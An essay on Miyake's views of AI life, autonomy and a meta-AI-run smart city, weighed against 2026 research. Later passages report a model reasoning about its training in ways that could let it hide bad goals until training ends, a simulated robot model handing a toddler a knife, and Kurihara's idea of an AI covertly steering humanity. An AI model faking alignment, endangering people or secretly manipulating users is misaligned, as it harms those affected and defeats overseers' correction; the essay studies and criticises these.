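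The same criticism applies to the sofa in *BioShock Infinite*. Its data let a character sit on it, but they don't make the character want to sit, as tiredness does for a person. Dreyfus concluded that a program would need a model of a body very like a human one, with needs, pleasures, pains and a cultural background, and Miyake's character has a few of these, represented as numbers.

The other answer comes from Heidegger's student Hans Jonas. A cell constantly takes in and expels matter, and it remains the same cell even after all its original material is gone. Jonas saw a first form of freedom in this, because the living form is not tied to any particular matter. He called it "needful freedom", since the cell dies if the exchange stops. Froese and Ziemke describe an organism as "being by doing", because it has to act to exist, and a machine as "being by being", because it exists whether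 or not it acts.

This gives "existence first" a clear meaning and test. Miyake's character fails the test because a player can save the game, switch off the console and load the same character a year later. A rule that made the character starve would only imitate the cell's need. Boden, whom Morioka cites, argues that a computer can model metabolism but cannot carry it out. If that is right, Eastern design cannot bring a purely software character to life by Jonas's standard.

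Morioka therefore looks to organisms. In an experiment published in 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues spread a starving slime mould through a maze and put food at two points. The organism withdrew from the dead ends and thickened along the shortest route between the food sources. Nakagaki and Ryo Kobayashi later found that its method gives quick, rough answers. Morioka thinks that solving the frame problem may require settling for a rough answer, and that slime moulds have probably solved it.

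Froese and Ziemke proposed putting bacteria inside a robot. Morioka reverses the idea and suggests putting tiny processors or artificial DNA inside a slime mould, which would then calculate to help itself survive. Morioka also warns that such an organism might escape and spread, and would need strict containment.

There is little evidence for the proposal. Finding food in a maze is one task in a setting the experimenters arranged, so it does not show that a slime mould could cope with whatever it met. There is also no guarantee that added computing power would serve the organism's needs, and the approach would be of no use to a game studio. But Morioka starts from something that has needs, and his is probably the most literal version of Eastern AI.

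The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. On this view, being good at calculation or conversation is little reason to think a system is conscious, and being alive is a much better reason. If Miyake's character is not alive, it is probably not conscious either, however well it plays its part.

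Seth's essay also warns anyone who makes companions. If people feel that a machine has feelings, companies can exploit them, and people who get used to treating the machine as though it had none may become more callous. A player who leaves a convincing companion in a burning building may be practising callousness even if nobody in the game is hurt. The risk grows with the developer's skill and exists even if the character has no inner life.

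William Haseltine, a former professor at Harvard Medical School, thinks that AI is already alive by any working definition from biology. In *A New Form Of Life*, Haseltine (2026) names four properties of life: reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment. A virus does nothing on its own but has all four once it is inside a cell. Haseltine answers the objection that AI depends on hardware and electricity from people by saying that humans depend on an atmosphere and a food chain.

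That reply is partly right, because every living thing depends on something. But a virus causes the cell to copy it, while engineers usually decide when to copy a model and which version to keep. The claim about "any working definition" is also too strong, because autopoiesis is a definition of life from biology that today's AI does not meet. Haseltine's list also works poorly for individuals, since a mule is alive but can rarely reproduce.

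By Haseltine's definition, the simulated racers that evolved on a track come closer to life than a companion in *Final Fantasy XV*, although they are crude vehicles that do not look alive and the companion has fifteen levels of decision-making. Both run on electricity, but the companion fails to meet the definition because it does not reproduce with variations that compete to survive. The racers were copied with random changes, and selection acted on the copies.

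Seth is writing about consciousness and Haseltine about life, so they disagree less directly than their titles suggest. Their views would conflict only if they meant the same thing by "life". Viruses are alive by Haseltine's definition, but few people think they are conscious. Anyone who wants to infer consciousness from life therefore needs a more demanding idea of life, probably one closer to Jonas's, in which a cell has to keep working to stay in existence.

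## AI agents and the smart city: Miyake's account of autonomy in 2026

In a lecture on 20 May 2026, Miyake applied the architecture of a game to a whole city. He was speaking to a study group at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that is considering how people and digital technology should relate in future. He focused more on autonomy than on life, and forecast when AI would become autonomous.

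### Three elements of intelligence

Miyake divides intelligence into intellectual ability, agency (主体性) and autonomy, and associates each with a kind of software.

| Element | Miyake's definition | Software that gains it | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual ability | A set of functions such as reasoning, learning, thinking and decision-making | Intelligent applications | In existence since the 1970s, advancing fast in the 2020s |
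| Agency | Entering deeply into the world, and acting with oneself as the starting point | AI agents | In existence since the 1990s, advancing fast from 2025 |
| Autonomy | Being aware of oneself in the world, and designing suitable learning within an environment | Autonomous AI | Does not exist yet, but will leap ahead in the 2030s |

An autonomous AI would contain agents, which contain intelligent applications. The middle row overstates the autonomy of today's agents. Most start work because a person gave them a task, so the person is still the starting point of the action.

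The forecast for the 2030s depends on what "autonomous" means, and Miyake defines it in more than one way. Another slide describes an autonomous AI as one that senses, judges and acts for itself, and an agent as one that does the same but has a single function. According to the official minutes, Miyake told the group that autonomous AI would set its own frames (the problem settings within which it works), act with agency and change itself.

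A household robot that could do any chore on request might meet the definition based on sensing, judging and acting. It would fail the other two if it never chose a task or redesigned its own learning. Two people looking at the same robot in 2039 could therefore disagree about whether Miyake's forecast was right.

### A city with a body and a consciousness

The city has the same three systems as a game. A meta-AI oversees the whole city. The counterparts to game characters are AIs for traffic, roads, buildings, squares and the movement of people. Spatial AI maintains a digital twin, a virtual copy continuously updated to match the real city. The local AIs cooperate with one another and report to the meta-AI, which can restrain them or delegate decisions to them.

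For example, if a burst pipe floods a street, sensors detect the water and the spatial AI updates the digital twin. The road's AI reports the problem to the meta-AI, which simulates several diversions and leaves the choice of routes to the traffic AI. The traffic AI changes the signals and reroutes delivery robots. The sensors then detect the changed traffic, and the loop starts again.

Miyake would also build some of the intelligence into the surroundings. A door or doorknob could guide a robot through a doorway, much as the sofa in *BioShock Infinite* shows characters where to sit. The spatial AI would combine building plans with scans to create a "common ground" that every agent could use, so a robot entering a building for the first time would already have the location of the stairs.

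People could build and test these engineering proposals one at a time. The example in the slides is modest, and running a real district would be far harder. At a civil engineering conference in December 2021, Ishimasa and Miyake proposed a smart city run by a meta-AI. They loaded a 3D model of the area around Tokyo's Shinagawa station into a game engine, and had to make the roads themselves because the model contained only buildings. They planned to give each road a level of service and let simulated citizens benefit from walking along it.

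Miyake also describes the city in psychological terms. The physical city is its body, a network of actors is its unconscious, and the network of AI agents is its consciousness. When the meta-AI uses a learned model of the city to simulate what might happen, Miyake calls this dreaming of the city.

These descriptions are analogies in which "consciousness" refers to the part of the system that has an overview and gives orders. A control room full of people does the same, but nobody thinks it gives the city experiences. The idea of an unconscious may still be useful to planners as a reminder that much of what happens in a city comes from habits and connections that no central system decided on.

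The analogy with a body works better because a city, unlike a game character, wears out, and an AI that managed the power grid would stop if the grid failed. This dependence is a little closer to a cell's need to keep itself going, although people would do most of the repairs and decide what the city was for.

When a member of the study group asked how cities differ from games, Miyake gave a reason to be careful about treating them alike. A game world is independent of reality, and its story, roles and setting determine its problems, whereas a real place and its digital copy keep extending each other. This difference matters for the meta-AI, which in a game can create a soldier and choose the soldier's mode. A city's residents have their own plans, which often conflict, and no designer has the authority to say what a good day in the city would be.

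### The mother AI

Today people have to learn many separate applications. Miyake expects each user to have a single agent instead, which will create other agents as needed. He also proposes a version for society as a whole, in which a "mother AI" creates agents and gives them knowledge. These agents talk to people and exchange knowledge with one another, and the mother AI eventually dissolves them and absorbs what they have learned.

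Much of this is ordinary engineering. A program can already start several agents, give each one instructions and collect their reports before shutting them down. Deciding what to keep is harder. If one agent picked up a false rumour or a resident's medical history, the mother AI could pass it on to every agent it created afterwards, and the slide includes no filter to prevent this.

The word "mother" is a loose analogy, since the agents are reabsorbed into the system that produced them. The arrangement is more like a company that sends out temporary staff and keeps their notes. It could become more lifelike if the agents varied and the more successful ones shaped the next generation, but Miyake's diagram shows only knowledge going out and coming back.

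### The frame argument

Miyake thinks autonomous AI does not exist yet, mainly because most AI cannot leave the frame that people give it, while people create frames from experience and can change them. A go program, for example, can find a brilliant move, but it can't decide that the players would enjoy a different game more. Miyake adds that AI never poses problems of its own and cannot solve even problems similar to the ones people set.

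In the lecture, Miyake also distinguishes open problems from closed ones, such as a game of shogi, in which nothing unexpected can happen. He thinks AI already outperforms people on closed problems but basically cannot handle open ones, and gives driving, bodily movement and new art as examples of what remains difficult.

When asked what work would be left for people if an AI were the boss, Miyake answered that people would "close" frames. For example, a customer might want a shop that feels more welcoming, and a person would talk with the customer until the wish became a specification that an AI could carry out. Miyake thinks this will remain human work because AI has great difficulty understanding human society.

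The claim about similar problems is wrong as a description of AI in late 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and kept only its own notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano or adding a number on an abacus.

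The test partly supports Miyake on open problems. Together, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. But they failed mainly for lack of skill. The testers set every goal and defined success, so the models did not have to decide what needed doing.

Another robot experiment is better evidence for Miyake because the models had to identify what mattered. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but often misunderstood it when they controlled a simulated robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure does not predict how often this would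 happen in a home. The results fit one of Miyake's slides, which lists GPT and Gemini under "language reasoning" and only a question mark under "spatial reasoning".

Scientific research is a stronger test of whether AI can work without a fixed path. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight new problems in AI research. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by a group of 24 human experts. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its lower end is above the human level.

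This is evidence against the view that AI can handle only problems in which every step is well defined. It does not show that AI can pose a problem, because the researchers chose all eight problems and supplied a way to score the answers. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they did not measure how well a model picks problems worth solving.

They did try removing part of the frame on four tasks, telling the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the model was at a disadvantage because the human experts had known the scoring method.

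The models' response is more revealing than the drop. In almost every run, they built their own tests to measure progress, and Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. This is a small example of closing a frame, which Miyake expects humans to do.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI classify 540 of the models' official submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. The experts mostly combined existing methods, as the better models did. The result therefore doesn't support Miyake, because it can't show that people have an originality that AI lacks.

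*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides more direct evidence about choosing problems. It asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% by chance. This favours Miyake's view, though the researchers' preferences could be wrong, and judging a proposal is different from thinking of one.

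Miyake's distinction between closed and open problems does not explain these research results well. The *TasteVal* problems allow many approaches and plenty of surprises, but they have a clear score, and AI does well on them. AI seems to need a way to tell whether it has succeeded more than it needs a world without surprises. Laundry does not fit this explanation, since anyone can check whether the clothes are in the machine.

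Even a capable AI might change cities slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed at which AI transforms society will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly AI's capabilities improve. If so, autonomous AI could arrive in the 2030s but Miyake's city could take much longer, because its transport operators, landlords and residents would all have to agree to let agents act for them.

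The most direct challenge to the claim that AI cannot leave its frame comes from *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research. While reading records of routine tests, Højmark and Newman noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect future models through training, although the tests mentioned neither training nor future models. Sometimes it also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be.

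This surprisingly resembles Miyake's definition of autonomy, which combines awareness of oneself in the world with designing one's own learning. But it is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is autonomous in that strong sense. The model reasoned this way only occasionally, and Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it picked up the habit of looking beyond the immediate task from pursuing rewards during training.

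Miyake therefore states the frame argument too broadly. AI can deal with unfamiliar problems, design experiments and improvise a measure of success. His claim that people still usually decide which problem is worth solving is better supported.

### Cooperating with an other

Frames also affect how people and AI relate to each other. A person can divide a large problem into smaller frames and give each one to an AI. Miyake regards an AI used this way as an extension of the person, and insists that this is not cooperation, which requires the AI to remain an other. For example, an editor who wants to cut the second chapter is an other, and may improve the book more than a spelling checker, which is an extension of the writer.

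Cooperation in Miyake's sense probably has to wait for autonomous AI, because an AI without aims or judgements of its own has nothing to bring to a disagreement. The agents in the lecture do not clearly meet this standard. Miyake expects people to relate to each other through their respective agents, but an agent that faithfully represents its user in a negotiation is still an extension of that user.

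Miyake also defines the singularity as the point at which the relation between people and AI moves to a new stage. The word usually refers to the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and progress becomes too fast to predict. One of Miyake's diagrams shows augmented humans and autonomous AI developing side by side and learning from each other until they cross a "singularity line". His definition covers how people would live with AI, but it is hard to test, since someone who confides in a chatbot every night could reasonably say that the new stage has already begun.

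Satoshi Kurihara, a professor at Keio University, also expects a move from tools to autonomous AI. In *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* ("Social Change Brought About by the Coexistence of People and AI"), an essay written as president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, Kurihara compares today's general AI to a multi-tool penknife whose user has to choose which blade to use. An autonomous AI would be a penknife that understood the situation and chose the blade itself.

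Kurihara's AI has less freedom than Miyake's. People would give it a broad purpose, such as keeping the house clean, and it would work out the smaller goals. Kurihara urges caution about letting AI evolve, because people could completely lose control of an AI that rewrote its own purposes. Miyake's future AI, which sets its own frames and changes itself, comes close to what Kurihara fears. The two views are compatible if the AI may redefine a problem but not the purpose behind it. A city AI whose purpose was to make a street safer could then decide to improve the lighting instead of slowing the traffic.

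Miyake's slides do not discuss risk, and the minutes record no comments from him on it. The closest the slides come is the meta-AI's ability to restrain the AIs below it, which would not help if the meta-AI itself were at fault. Højmark and Newman describe a more specific danger, that a model that reasons about its own training could preserve bad goals by behaving well until training ends. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect other goals.

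At the meeting where Miyake spoke, a member of the group asked two other speakers whether people's choices would still be their own once AI could steer them. One of them, Masahiko Inami of the University of Tokyo, replied that the discussion should assume AI can manipulate people's choices. The question applies directly to Miyake's city, which includes an AI to monitor and control people's movement.

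Kurihara is more willing to accept this kind of influence. The essay imagines an AI that watches over humanity like the Buddha in *Journey to the West*, who lets the Monkey King travel freely while the Monkey King doesn't know he is still in the Buddha's palm. Kurihara's only complaint about the story is that the Buddha reveals himself. The AI would nudge people towards solving global problems while they believed they were doing it themselves. Such an AI could not be an other in Miyake's sense, because people can't disagree with something they don't know is there.
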